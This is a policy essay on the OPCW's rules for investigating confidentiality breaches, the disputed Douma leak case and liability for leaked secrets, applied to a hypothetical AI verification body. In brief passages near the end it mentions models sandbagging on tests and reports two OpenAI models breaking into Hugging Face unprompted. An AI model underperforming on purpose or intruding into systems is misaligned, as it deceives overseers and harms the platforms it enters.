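When OPCW information may have leaked, the Director-General has to find out what happened and who was responsible, following the procedure in Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality. The OPCW used this procedure in 2019 after a leak about an alleged chemical attack in Syria, and people were still arguing about the result in 2026.

### Breaches and violations

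A **breach** of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or company, whatever the intention or the consequences. A **violation** is a failure to follow the handling rules that creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nobody sees the information. An inspector who leaves notes about the thiodiglycol plant on a train has committed a violation, and there is also a breach if another passenger reads them.

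Because violating the rules is enough, the Director-General can discipline a careless employee without proving that a stranger read the confidential notes, which is often impossible. Motive is no defence, so an employee who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing commits a breach, as does one who sells it, although the sale would probably count as more serious.

### What starts an investigation

The Director-General must investigate if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, even if they do not prove it. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the Director-General judges whether the indication is sufficient. The suspect may be a staff member, a contractor, an outside laboratory or a government official.

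If a State Party alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. The government should make the allegation in writing and, as far as it can, describe what leaked, when and where, and what damage it expects. A company, such as the owner of the thiodiglycol plant, could send its evidence to the OPCW, but only a government's allegation would make an investigation compulsory.

The Director-General must immediately notify the governments and staff involved of a decision to proceed with an investigation. This is fair to the accused, but gives a guilty employee time to delete messages from a private phone.

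### From preliminary review to final report

Investigators first conduct a preliminary review to determine whether there is a prima facie case, an allegation with enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If there isn't, the Director-General can close the investigation, which gives some protection against politically motivated allegations by governments. If there is a case and it affects a State Party's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but shares details only if that State Party agrees.

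Investigators can then collect documents, interview staff in confidence, and consult the governments concerned and any companies those governments nominate. Staff must supply the relevant facts, but governments need to cooperate only as far as possible. Investigators may not coerce anyone.

Once there is a prima facie case against a serving employee, the OPCW can restrict their access to information, change their duties, suspend them or stop their pay until the investigation ends. The employee should receive a registered letter that gives the reasons and explains how to challenge the decision. Restricting access is easy to justify because it can prevent another leak, but stopping pay protects no information and may punish an innocent person. If the evidence points to a government, the Director-General can only propose measures for the Council to decide on.

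An OPCW investigation that lasts more than three months requires a progress report, which the suspects do not receive. That pace would be far too slow for stolen model weights. An AI verification body would need to try to contain such a leak within hours, before it knew who was responsible, but the OPCW can use its interim powers only after investigators have established a prima facie case.

The Director-General prepares the final report in two forms so that the investigation does not spread the secret. The full version goes only to those directly involved, including the accused and any government that made the allegation. Any State Party may ask for the edited version. The Director-General also summarises the case in the annual report on confidentiality. If the investigators find no breach or violation, the report should clear the accused.

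If they do find a breach, the report should assess how serious it was. The Policy lists four factors:

- whether the person acted deliberately, negligently or by accident
- whether they broke the Policy or a specific agreement, such as a secrecy agreement
- how much damage the breach did or could do
- how much anyone gained from it.

A government that made the allegation and remains dissatisfied can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, which handles disputes over breaches.

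### Sanctions and immunity

The OPCW disciplines serving staff under its staff rules, and they can appeal. The penalties for former staff are written censure, a ban on future employment at the OPCW, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its Provident Fund. The Director-General can impose these without a recommendation from the Joint Disciplinary Committee, which removes one check on the decision. A former inspector with a good job elsewhere may care little about these penalties, except for the loss of money.

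International officials usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts. The Director-General can waive it for current and former staff, but only when a serious breach has caused damage and investigators have established individual responsibility for it. The person can appeal the waiver. Even with a waiver, legal action requires a country with jurisdiction to have a suitable law and be willing to use it, so the Director-General is supposed to consult on this when deciding whether to waive immunity.

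A government that appears responsible for a breach must explain how it handled the information and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General may also ask the Council to do more. The Policy sets no penalty for the government itself.

### The Douma leak

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an alleged chemical attack in Douma, a town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in response. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which was responsible for establishing whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, published its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

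That May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group that disputed such attacks, published a 15-page engineering assessment by an OPCW inspector, Ian Henderson. He thought two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which implied that rebels might have staged the attack. Two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end, the OPCW suspended Henderson and escorted him from the building, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026). The website's author, who also wrote *Denying the Obvious*, strongly criticizes Henderson's supporters.

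The full investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020. Director-General Fernando Arias put his deputy in charge, and two outside investigators assisted (OPCW, 2020). They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspector A and Inspector B to protect their rights. By then it was widely known that A was Henderson and B was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had drafted much of the mission's early reporting and left the OPCW in August 2018.

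The evidence against Henderson was fairly concrete. In July 2018 he contacted companies about a study of the cylinders without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He then recruited university professors and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later, he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the earlier instruction, and told that official he would give the university only public material. But the USB drive he gave the professors contained documents and images that were classified as Highly Protected at the time. He also exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to know its contents.

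The case against Whelan depended more on conversations. According to the OPCW's report, after he left the organisation he kept approaching its staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, which some of them had no need to know. Al-Bab also describes an October 2019 meeting in Brussels where Whelan, under the name "Alex", presented his evidence to an invited panel. That looks like a clearer breach than talking to former colleagues, but the OPCW's report does not mention it.

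The investigators found too little evidence to conclude that either man had given the assessment to the website. Both refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people he had shown it to. The OPCW said both men had a duty to help, but it could not compel them. By the time the report appeared, neither man had an OPCW salary or account that it could cut off.

The report nevertheless called the breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious. "Deliberate" and "premeditated" fit Henderson's dealings with the professors. But the report judged the breaches serious partly because his assessment was used to question the OPCW's competence and credibility. Much of the damage to the OPCW's reputation came from the assessment's publication, and the investigators had not shown that either man was responsible for that. The report also does not identify any private gain.

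In response, the OPCW made confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and required them to confirm each year that they understood their duties. It also began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations.

### The whistleblowing claim

Supporters of the two men regard them as whistleblowers. Arias told member governments that they were "not whistleblowers" but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson himself said he disliked the term in his *Statement by Ian Henderson* (2020), delivered by video to a meeting Russia convened at the United Nations.

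Whelan's main complaint was that the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who he says ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims. By his own account, Whelan (2026) tried to raise this internally before he went public. He wrote to Arias in March 2019, got no reply, and then asked for a meeting. In June, Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement without addressing his concerns. In August, Whelan emailed two former colleagues, who forwarded the message to Arias's chief of cabinet. The reply, which Whelan saw only when the OPCW later submitted it in a legal case, relayed Arias's instructions to "not engage with this person". Whelan learned the same day that he was a suspect in the leak.

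Whelan's letters to Arias may have counted against him. Aaron Maté, a journalist who has long supported Whelan, writes in *'Highly Protected'* (Transcend Media Service, 2026) that one charge concerned two letters containing Highly Protected information from the toxicologists. The OPCW complained that this information did not appear in the published report. Maté calls this an admission that the OPCW suppressed the evidence. The passage he quotes confirms that the OPCW left the information out but doesn't explain why.

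Whelan's account warrants caution. The OPCW says he agreed in writing to the interim report released in 2018. He left before the last seven months of the investigation, when the mission did most of its analysis and received laboratory results he never saw. In 2023 the OPCW team that identifies attackers attributed the attack to a Syrian military helicopter, and its toxicologist found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. None of this shows whether the mission was right to omit the German opinion.

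The OPCW also had good reasons for secrecy in Syria. It kept witnesses anonymous for their safety, and it did not name the experts it consulted so that outsiders could not pressure them. The OPCW could not promise future witnesses anonymity if each inspector could decide which documents to make public.

But the need-to-know rule makes scientific criticism difficult. A scientist with doubts about a result would normally show the work to colleagues. Henderson's colleagues might have found mistakes in his assessment, yet showing it to seven of them was one of his violations. Someone who has left the OPCW has even fewer options. Whelan could not lawfully discuss the details outside the organisation, and its head had told staff not to talk to him.

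An inspector in that position needs someone independent who is cleared to see the evidence and can judge whether an omission matters. That reviewer could have examined the toxicologists' opinion without publishing it. If the reviewer had found the concern unfounded, the OPCW would have had a better answer than citing its secrecy rules.

### Syria's questions

In April 2020 Syria, whose forces were accused of the attack, sent the OPCW 11 questions, published in *Note Verbal* (Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, 2020). Syria asked why the OPCW had investigated the leak without addressing the contents of the leaked documents, and argued that the investigation confirmed they were official. That is partly right, since an organisation cannot easily dismiss a document as fake while investigating who leaked it. But the OPCW maintained that Henderson's assessment was a personal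 paper that used incomplete information.

The OPCW replied that the investigators' job was to determine whether staff had violated their duty to protect information, and "not to assess the content". This limit is sensible because a disclosure can be unauthorised whether or not the document is correct, and investigators who specialise in leaks may know little about ballistics.

Arias himself went beyond that limit in February, when he presented the findings and told governments that the two inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". He may have been right, but the investigation had not tested those conclusions, and its findings about emails and a USB drive could not establish how the cylinders reached the building.

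Syria also asked why Henderson's consultations with professors counted as a breach of confidentiality when the mission had also shared information with outside engineering experts. The OPCW answered that it had authorised the mission's consultations and put protections in place, whereas Henderson had neither valid permission nor secure channels. That answer is consistent with the Policy's rules on outside recipients.

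Syria also asked how the OPCW had prevented the outside investigators from leaking. The OPCW replied that they had signed secrecy agreements, received security training and used laptops with encrypted disks, and that it had kept all the evidence itself. Its reply on Henderson's role was less satisfying. Syria said that an official notification of 27 April 2018 had listed him as a member of the team, but the OPCW simply repeated that only Inspector B had belonged to the mission.

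### The tribunal's ruling

Arias censured both men in 2020 and barred Whelan from working for the OPCW again. The ban mattered because the OPCW had already rehired each man once after a gap of several years.

Whelan appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025, according to Al-Bab. He had asked for €350,000 and received €20,000 in moral damages. Almassian, in *Whistleblower Vindicated*, adds that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. Almassian sides with Whelan. Al-Bab does not, but it agrees that he won on due process and that the tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma.

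The ruling makes Whelan's response to the investigators look more reasonable. Al-Bab reports that he had answered their invitation with questions about their procedure and the scope of the inquiry. The OPCW treated this as a refusal to cooperate, but someone who doesn't know the charges has good reason to ask. The OPCW had also assured Syria that it had strictly applied its procedures. Even if it followed every step in Part IX, that evidently did not make the sanction lawful.

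The tribunal did not decide whether Whelan was a whistleblower, so the ruling gives other inspectors little guidance. The tribunal was similarly narrow in Francesco Zambon's case against the World Health Organization (WHO). The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* notes that he won 15,000 Swiss francs because the WHO had failed to distance itself publicly from an official's remarks, not for retaliating against him.

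### An investigation under the Director-General

The Policy makes the Director-General directly responsible for an investigation, even if the leaked documents criticise the organisation's own work. Arias opened the Douma leak investigation, chose who would lead it, received the findings and decided on the sanctions. Arab News reported that he publicly defended the Douma report at the OPCW's annual conference while the investigation was still running. The outside investigators provided some independence, but they worked under his deputy.

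None of this shows that the findings were wrong, since a forensic examination can find Highly Protected files on a USB drive regardless of who ordered it. But Arias's position made the investigation easy to dismiss. The Courage Foundation, which organised Whelan's Brussels presentation, complained that the OPCW had failed to find the leaker and had instead harshly criticised two scientists who had raised concerns.

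One remedy would be for someone other than the Director-General to choose the investigators and decide on sanctions whenever a leak concerns criticism of the Director-General's work. A standing outside panel with security clearance would be better placed to do this than the Executive Council, where governments on both sides of a case like Douma would want a say. The panel would have to be set up before the leak, because members who had just disagreed over a report would be unlikely to agree on who should sit on it.

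## Disputes, liability and compensation

The OPCW already has a standing panel outside the Director-General's control, the Confidentiality Commission. It hears disputes that governments or the OPCW bring, but not complaints from staff. It has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Each State Party may nominate one citizen, and the Conference appoints members for two-year terms, with a limit of three in a row. Members serve as individuals and may not hold another OPCW post or have financial ties to the organisation. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) lists the current members, who include citizens of Britain, China, Iran and Russia but nobody from the United States.

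### How a case would run

Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), only a State Party, the Director-General or the Conference can start a case. The claimant files a statement that describes the alleged leak, estimates the damage and names the remedy it wants. The other side has 30 days to answer. Within another 21 days, the chair must offer mediation, in which one or more commission members look for a settlement both sides can accept.

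If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing, where each side must prove the facts it relies on. If both sides prefer, a five-member panel can try to bring them to an agreement, and each side may nominate one member. The Commission then has 30 days to issue a non-binding report on whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, how much damage it did and what the remedy should be.

Under the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, the Commission can make a binding decision only between two States Parties that have both agreed to arbitration. The Commission's operating procedures seem slightly broader because they also include arbitration rules for disputes between a state and an international organisation. The OPCW could perhaps agree to arbitrate under those rules, but it is not obliged to.

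The Commission can also require the Director-General to open an investigation or to look into further issues after one has finished. That power could have helped after the Douma leak, but a government would first have had to bring a dispute, and Syria's questions to the OPCW did not start a dispute.

According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997), the Commission's first members worried that it could look like a conflict of interest if the OPCW's legal office kept the records in disputes involving the OPCW. They proposed giving the job to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague that administers international disputes. They also asked who should pay for a case. Under the later rules, the parties pay, which could deter a poor government with a small claim.

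### No sign of a case

The Commission appears never to have heard a case. It must tell the Conference each year what kinds of dispute it has considered and how they ended, so even a secret case should leave some record. The document list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes the Commission's rules and the reports of its first two meetings, but nothing about a dispute.

Members have practised resolving disputes instead. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997) came with a decision to fund up to three days of training a year in resolving disputes. At the annual meeting in May 2018, when the Commission was more than 20 years old, members reviewed their procedures and ran a simulated exercise. The Deputy Director-General called them well equipped to do their job "if called upon" (OPCW (2018)). The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures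 of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only corrected references to paragraphs of the Policy that had been renumbered in 2017. The references had been out of date for about five years, which suggests that nobody was using the rules. For the October 2025 meeting, the OPCW again explained which disputes the Commission may consider, but did not mention any that it had considered.

Governments have had grounds for complaint, including each other's errors in handling confidential information, though some of those errors may have done no harm. They may settle such matters privately, and may also see little point in paying for a procedure that ends in a report the other side can ignore.

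### Why the OPCW does not pay

Two rules protect the OPCW from claims for damages. Like most international organisations, it has immunity from national courts, so a judge would normally refuse to hear the case. Under paragraph 22 of its Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW is also not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so it would owe nothing even if it waived its immunity.

Paragraph 22 covers breaches that staff members commit. If an outside hacker stole a file because the OPCW had neglected its computer security, the victim could argue that paragraph 22 doesn't apply, and the OPCW could reply that any neglect was also a failure by staff. Immunity would probably prevent a court from deciding who was right.

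The Policy leaves compensation to governments but does not require them to provide any. A government may negotiate its own arrangement with the OPCW, which could in principle cover compensation.

Negotiators of the failed biological weapons protocol considered going further. The draft that Pearson and Sims examined would have expressly let a government bring a dispute over a leak that had damaged one of its companies. It also contained wording on waiving the organisation's own immunity, in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

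### What the injured company can do

Suppose an inspector sells details of the thiodiglycol plant's process to a foreign rival, and the owner loses €15 million in sales. The owner first has to persuade its own government to complain, because a company's complaint does not by itself oblige the Director-General to investigate. The Policy also doesn't mention the company among those who should receive the full report.

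If the report is unsatisfactory, the government can take the dispute to the Commission, but the company cannot. The Commission may let a third party with a "substantial interest" make a submission. The company would surely qualify, but the Commission could still refuse. Any settlement would be between the government and the OPCW. If the OPCW agreed to pay, the Commission's rules would not require the government to pass the money on to the company.

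The owner could try to sue the inspector if the Director-General waived the inspector's immunity, but an inspector who earned about $100,000 a year could not pay €15 million.

The rival is a better defendant because it has money and no immunity. But the owner would have to sue under foreign law and show where the rival got the process. The best evidence might be in the OPCW's confidential files, which the release rules would make hard to obtain.

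OPCW staff are better protected in disputes with the organisation than the companies they inspect are. Brendan Whelan, a former inspector, could take his case against the OPCW to an independent tribunal, but the owner of an inspected plant has no equivalent option.

### Suing one's own government

The United States dealt with this problem in its implementing law of 1998, now section 6713 of Title 22 of the US Code. A company that loses a secret through an OPCW inspection can sue the American government, which can't claim sovereign immunity, the usual defence that a state can't be sued without its consent. The law treats an inspector's actions under the Convention as actions of the United States for a public purpose, so the company can rely on the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. The company can also sue over other wrongful acts by inspectors.

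A company that claims inspectors took its property must notify the US National Authority at least a year before it sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. The U.S. Government's *Ex. Ord. No. 13128* (1999) assigns that role to the State Department. During that year, the department must seek redress for the company through diplomacy and any other remedy it considers appropriate, including those in the Convention.

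The rules on proof are especially generous to the company, which needs only enough evidence to make it plausible that an OPCW official disclosed or took its proprietary information without permission. The government must then disprove the claim. The court must consider how valuable and how widely available the information was, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection". A company that can't find the leaker can therefore use the timing of a rival's new product as evidence.

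This puts the risk on the government that chose to join the treaty, which is fairer than leaving it with a company that had no say. But the timing of a new product is weak evidence of a leak, because chemists often reach similar results independently. A government would also find it hard to prove that no inspector ever spoke to a rival, so taxpayers will sometimes pay for a leak that never happened.

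The U.S. Government also seeks to recover the money it pays out. The Attorney General can sue a foreign country in Washington if that country directed one of its citizens to leak information while serving as an inspector and then refuses to reimburse the United States. The law also imposes sanctions on foreign companies and countries that knowingly helped with the disclosure, lasting at least ten years for companies and at least five for countries. Full repayment can end the sanctions early, and the President may waive those on a country for national security reasons.

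Inspectors also face the ten-year sanctions, which can include frozen assets, if a court holds the United States liable for what they did, even if they did not act deliberately. Because the burden of proof shifts to the government, a company could win because the government failed to disprove its claim, and the inspector might then face sanctions for a leak that nobody had proved. That may make some experts reluctant to inspect American plants.

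Australia took the opposite approach. Under section 103 of its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as Parliament passed it, nothing in the Act makes Australia liable for what the OPCW or its inspectors do. A company could still try to bring a claim under another law. The Act does have a section on compensation for damage to electronic equipment, so its drafters had thought about what searches and inspections might cost a business. Its secrecy offence, which carries up to two years in prison, applies to Australian officials and consultants but not to the OPCW's inspectors.

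Other countries also punish wrongful disclosure, with prison terms of up to ten years under South African rules and up to two under a British law (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*). Prison sentences may deter officials, but they don't compensate a company for lost sales. Tanzman and Kellman add that many countries treat business secrets as property that the state can't take without fair compensation. A company in one of these countries might be able to sue without a special law, but it would have to convince a judge that its own government was responsible for what an international inspector did, a question the American law settles in advance.

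### The Seabed Authority can be liable

Governments can agree to make an international organisation liable for leaks, as they did with the International Seabed Authority. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Authority issues contracts to explore and mine the deep seabed outside national waters, and contractors must send it valuable data about what they find.

Article 22 of that convention's Annex III makes the Authority liable for damage from wrongful acts in the exercise of its powers. These expressly include violations of Article 168(2), which forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and proprietary data, even after they leave. The Authority must pay for the "actual amount of damage", less an allowance for the contractor's own contribution to it. A company sponsored by a member state can bring the claim itself, before a special chamber of the International Tribunal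 for the Law of the Sea, and the chamber's decision is binding. The owner of the thiodiglycol plant has none of these rights against the OPCW.

The difference probably reflects bargaining power. A mining company chooses to apply for a contract, and could invest elsewhere if it thought the Authority might lose its survey data. A chemical company must accept inspection or stop making the chemical, so negotiators did not need to offer compensation to get it to take part.

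Even so, a mining company's right to compensation may be worth little, because the Authority is much smaller than the OPCW. If the Authority leaked a survey worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company might win its case but the Authority might be unable to pay.

### Should an inspectorate pay?

The main argument for liability is that an organisation takes more care when it has to pay for its mistakes. A Director-General deciding whether to replace an old computer system would have to consider the compensation the organisation might owe as well as the price of a new system. Companies might also cooperate more readily if they could be compensated. The chemical industry accepted the Convention without this protection, but its secrets were easier to shield during an inspection than an AI model would be.

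The opposing argument is that governments provide almost all of the organisation's money, so countries that had done nothing wrong, including the victim's own, would pay for a leak. If they refused to increase their contributions, the inspectorate would have to cut inspections. Inspectors who feared claims might also leave behind a document they needed because carrying it was risky.

Liability would also give governments a way to sabotage the inspectorate. A government could steal a valuable secret from it, deny the theft and leave the inspectorate to pay the owner. A more valuable secret would benefit the thief more and also cost the inspectorate more in compensation.

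These objections are strongest against unlimited liability. An inspectorate could instead be liable up to a fixed amount, and only when it had broken its own security rules. The company could have the right to bring the claim itself. This would keep much of the inspectorate's incentive to be careful. The inspectorate would not automatically owe compensation for a theft by a determined government, though lawyers would argue about whether better security could have stopped it.

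### When the claim exceeds the budget

In the mid-2020s the OPCW's budget was less than €100 million a year. A budget of €100 million could just about cover the thiodiglycol owner's €15 million loss, but the OPCW would have to make painful cuts elsewhere.

An AI model is worth much more. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, cost $191 million. If a euro is worth about a dollar, compensation of that size would take almost two years of the OPCW's entire budget. The leading models of late 2026 probably cost a good deal more. Compensation for a model that cost €1 billion to train would take ten years of the budget.

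Training cost is only a rough guide to the damage from the theft of a model, because the developer still has a copy and can keep selling access to it. The developer might lose less than the training cost if it was about to replace the model, or more if a rival used the weights to undercut its prices. Neither the training cost nor the developer's loss includes harm to other people if someone removes the model's safeguards and misuses it.

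**Insurance** would spread the cost over time. If the chance of losing a €1 billion model were 1% a year, the expected annual loss would be €10 million, a tenth of the budget, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and profit. At 5%, the expected loss would be €50 million. An insurer could not work out the real figure from past losses, because there is no record of inspectorates losing model weights. If the inspectorate kept five such models on one system, a single break-in could cost €5 billion. Insurers also commonly exclude some attacks by governments, and governments are among the most likely thieves. An insurer's demands for better security would be useful, but the inspectorate would have to tell another group of outsiders, the insurer's experts, how it protected its secrets.

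**State guarantees** could cover much larger sums, because governments can borrow or raise taxes. The members of an AI agreement could promise to share the cost of any leak in the same proportions as they fund the inspectorate. If the developer's home country paid a fifth of the budget, it would also pay a fifth of the compensation. The other members would have to agree to send money to a foreign company, perhaps one that competed with their own, and they would have a strong incentive to claim that the leak came from somewhere else.

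The developer would be safer if its own government compensated it first and then tried to recover the money from the other members, much as the United States does for chemical companies. A dispute between governments would then delay repayment to a treasury, which can wait longer than a company.

A cap keeps liability affordable by leaving the victim to bear any loss above it. A cap of €20 million per leak would cover the thiodiglycol owner's loss in full, but it would pay the developer of a model that cost €1 billion to train only 2% of that cost. A higher cap would compensate the developer better but would again risk bankrupting the inspectorate.

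A capped claim against the inspectorate, with the home government paying any remainder, would clearly improve on the OPCW's rules for ordinary commercial secrets. For model weights, though, the home government would have to pay nearly all of the compensation. A developer whose government refused to promise that in advance would have good reason not to let the weights leave its buildings.

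## What an AI verification body would hold and how such data are protected today

The information an AI verification body would need depends on what the agreement restricts. Under most proposals, the body would check one or more of four things: where the AI chips are, how large the training runs were, whether developers ran the required tests, and what a model already in use can do.

Under most of the proposals, a verifier would mainly collect data about hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only three would have the verifier re-run some of a developer's declared work to check it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, chips suit verification because they are physical, countable and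 made by very few companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Collecting hardware data also helps confidentiality, because a count of chips reveals much less than data about the work they do.

### The least each claim requires

To check where chips are, a verifier needs their number, type and approximate location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that answer signals from servers around the world, so that the delays show roughly where each chip is. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They warn that current chips are probably not secure enough for this, because an owner could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location. Until chips are secure enough, inspectors would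 have to visit sites and count the chips, which would show them more than they need to see.

MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to do that many, so 1,600 would need about a week. If a data centre with 1,600 chips can account for all but three days of its computing time in a year, too little is left for a banned run there. The verifier can work this out without seeing any code or data, but it needs evidence that the accounts are true. Under one proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier would keep only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that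 enter and leave the building, and later compare them with the declared work. The verifier would also need accounts from other sites, because a violator could spread one run across several.

For required tests, the verifier needs to know which test the developer ran, on which model, and whether the model passed. It also needs proof that the developer tested the same model it released. The developer can keep the questions, answers and exact score to itself. But this information only shows that the developer followed the procedure, and a model can pass a poor test and still be dangerous.

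Nobody yet knows how little information is enough to verify what a deployed model can do. The UN board considers current methods of examining a model's inner workings inadequate to prove anything reliably to outsiders. Evaluators were still falling behind the models' capabilities in 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work. A model may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Verifiers who suspect this will want more than the model's answers to their questions, and may ask for a version without safeguards or for the weights themselves.

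In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about acting sooner, because physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Relying on physical access would make the earliest agreement the most intrusive, when the verification body would have the least experience of keeping secrets.

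### What MIRI's draft treaty says about secrets

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty, so its secrecy rules can be compared with the OPCW's. Countries would report any training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations before it began, and the report would include all the training code and data. Staff of the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would get supervised access to this material, with logs and protections against copying. They could review it at the training site but could not take data or storage devices away. This resembles the OPCW's practice of leaving sensitive plans at the plant.

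But the same article requires countries to provide checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, whenever the inspectorate asks. It does not specify whether the inspectorate would receive its own copy or examine one on site. This requirement could cover the most valuable models, because the draft counts further training of an existing model as a training run. A developer that adjusted a leading model using more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations would have to provide the model's weights on request, even if the original training had exceeded the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.

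Article X requires the inspectorate to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. Under the same article, the inspectorate must give the United States and China everything it receives and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. A French developer's training records could therefore go to the governments of the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Scher and colleagues believe that both powers would insist on checking compliance for themselves. They are probably right, but the rule leaves developers in every other country with little protection.

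By contrast, under MIRI's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency would share nothing about a declared training run unless it found a violation. All members would then receive enough information to judge the violation for themselves. This is stricter than the OPCW's practice of sending declarations to every member. It would suit developers much better, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency to recognise a violation.

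### AI data in the OPCW's categories

The OPCW classifies information into three levels by the damage that disclosure would cause. If an AI verification body used the same levels, its files might be classified as follows.

| Data | Likely level | Reason | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations | Protected | They show a country's computing power, though outsiders can estimate much of it | Exact coordinates and military sites may need Highly Protected |
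| Training logs | Highly Protected | Like a process flow diagram, they show how the developer makes its product | A single total of operations may need only Protected |
| Model weights | Highly Protected | Anyone with a copy has the finished model | Weights that the developer has published are not secret |
| Training data | Highly Protected | They can include licensed work, personal information and the developer's choice of material | Public web pages are not secret, but the selection may be |
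| Evaluation results | Protected | They show rivals where a model is strong or weak | A simple pass could be public; a way round the safeguards needs Highly Protected |
| Incident reports | Restricted | Other developers and governments need the warning | A report of a flaw that nobody has fixed needs Highly Protected |

A register of AI chips would add mainly their locations to what is already known, and an attacker needs those locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house only 15% of them. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in fewer places, partly because such sites "are easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". Their draft register would also list serial numbers and the connections between chips,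 and countries would update it every 90 days. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons is a precedent for keeping locations secret, since the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their weapons under a classified agreement.

A high confidentiality level would not keep the register from other governments if the body also copied the OPCW's access rules, which entitle every member to declarations. Under the OPCW's rule on derived documents, a verifier who tested a model by using its weights would have to mark even a one-word result Highly Protected, unless the developer's government agreed to lower the level. The lower levels in the table for evaluation results and incident reports would then seldom apply.

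The case for sharing incident reports widely grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Secrecy rules that delayed such a warning could leave the next target exposed.

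### The EU's powers and duties

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers much like an inspectorate's. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. This access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission must specify the technical means and conditions in each decision, so it could choose to examine weights on the developer's computers, but the regulation does not require this.

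According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, everyone who applies the Act must keep information confidential and protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and using their powers, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. The Commission and EU governments may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately, and Article 78 does not require the developer's consent for this.

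The Commission can also order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do with the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is reasonable because such a log could show the developer the test questions. But the developer then loses its record of what the evaluators opened or copied, which would be some of the best evidence after a leak. The OPCW, by contrast, gives the host copies of what its inspectors gather. An independent log that the developer could see only after a suspected leak might protect both sides.

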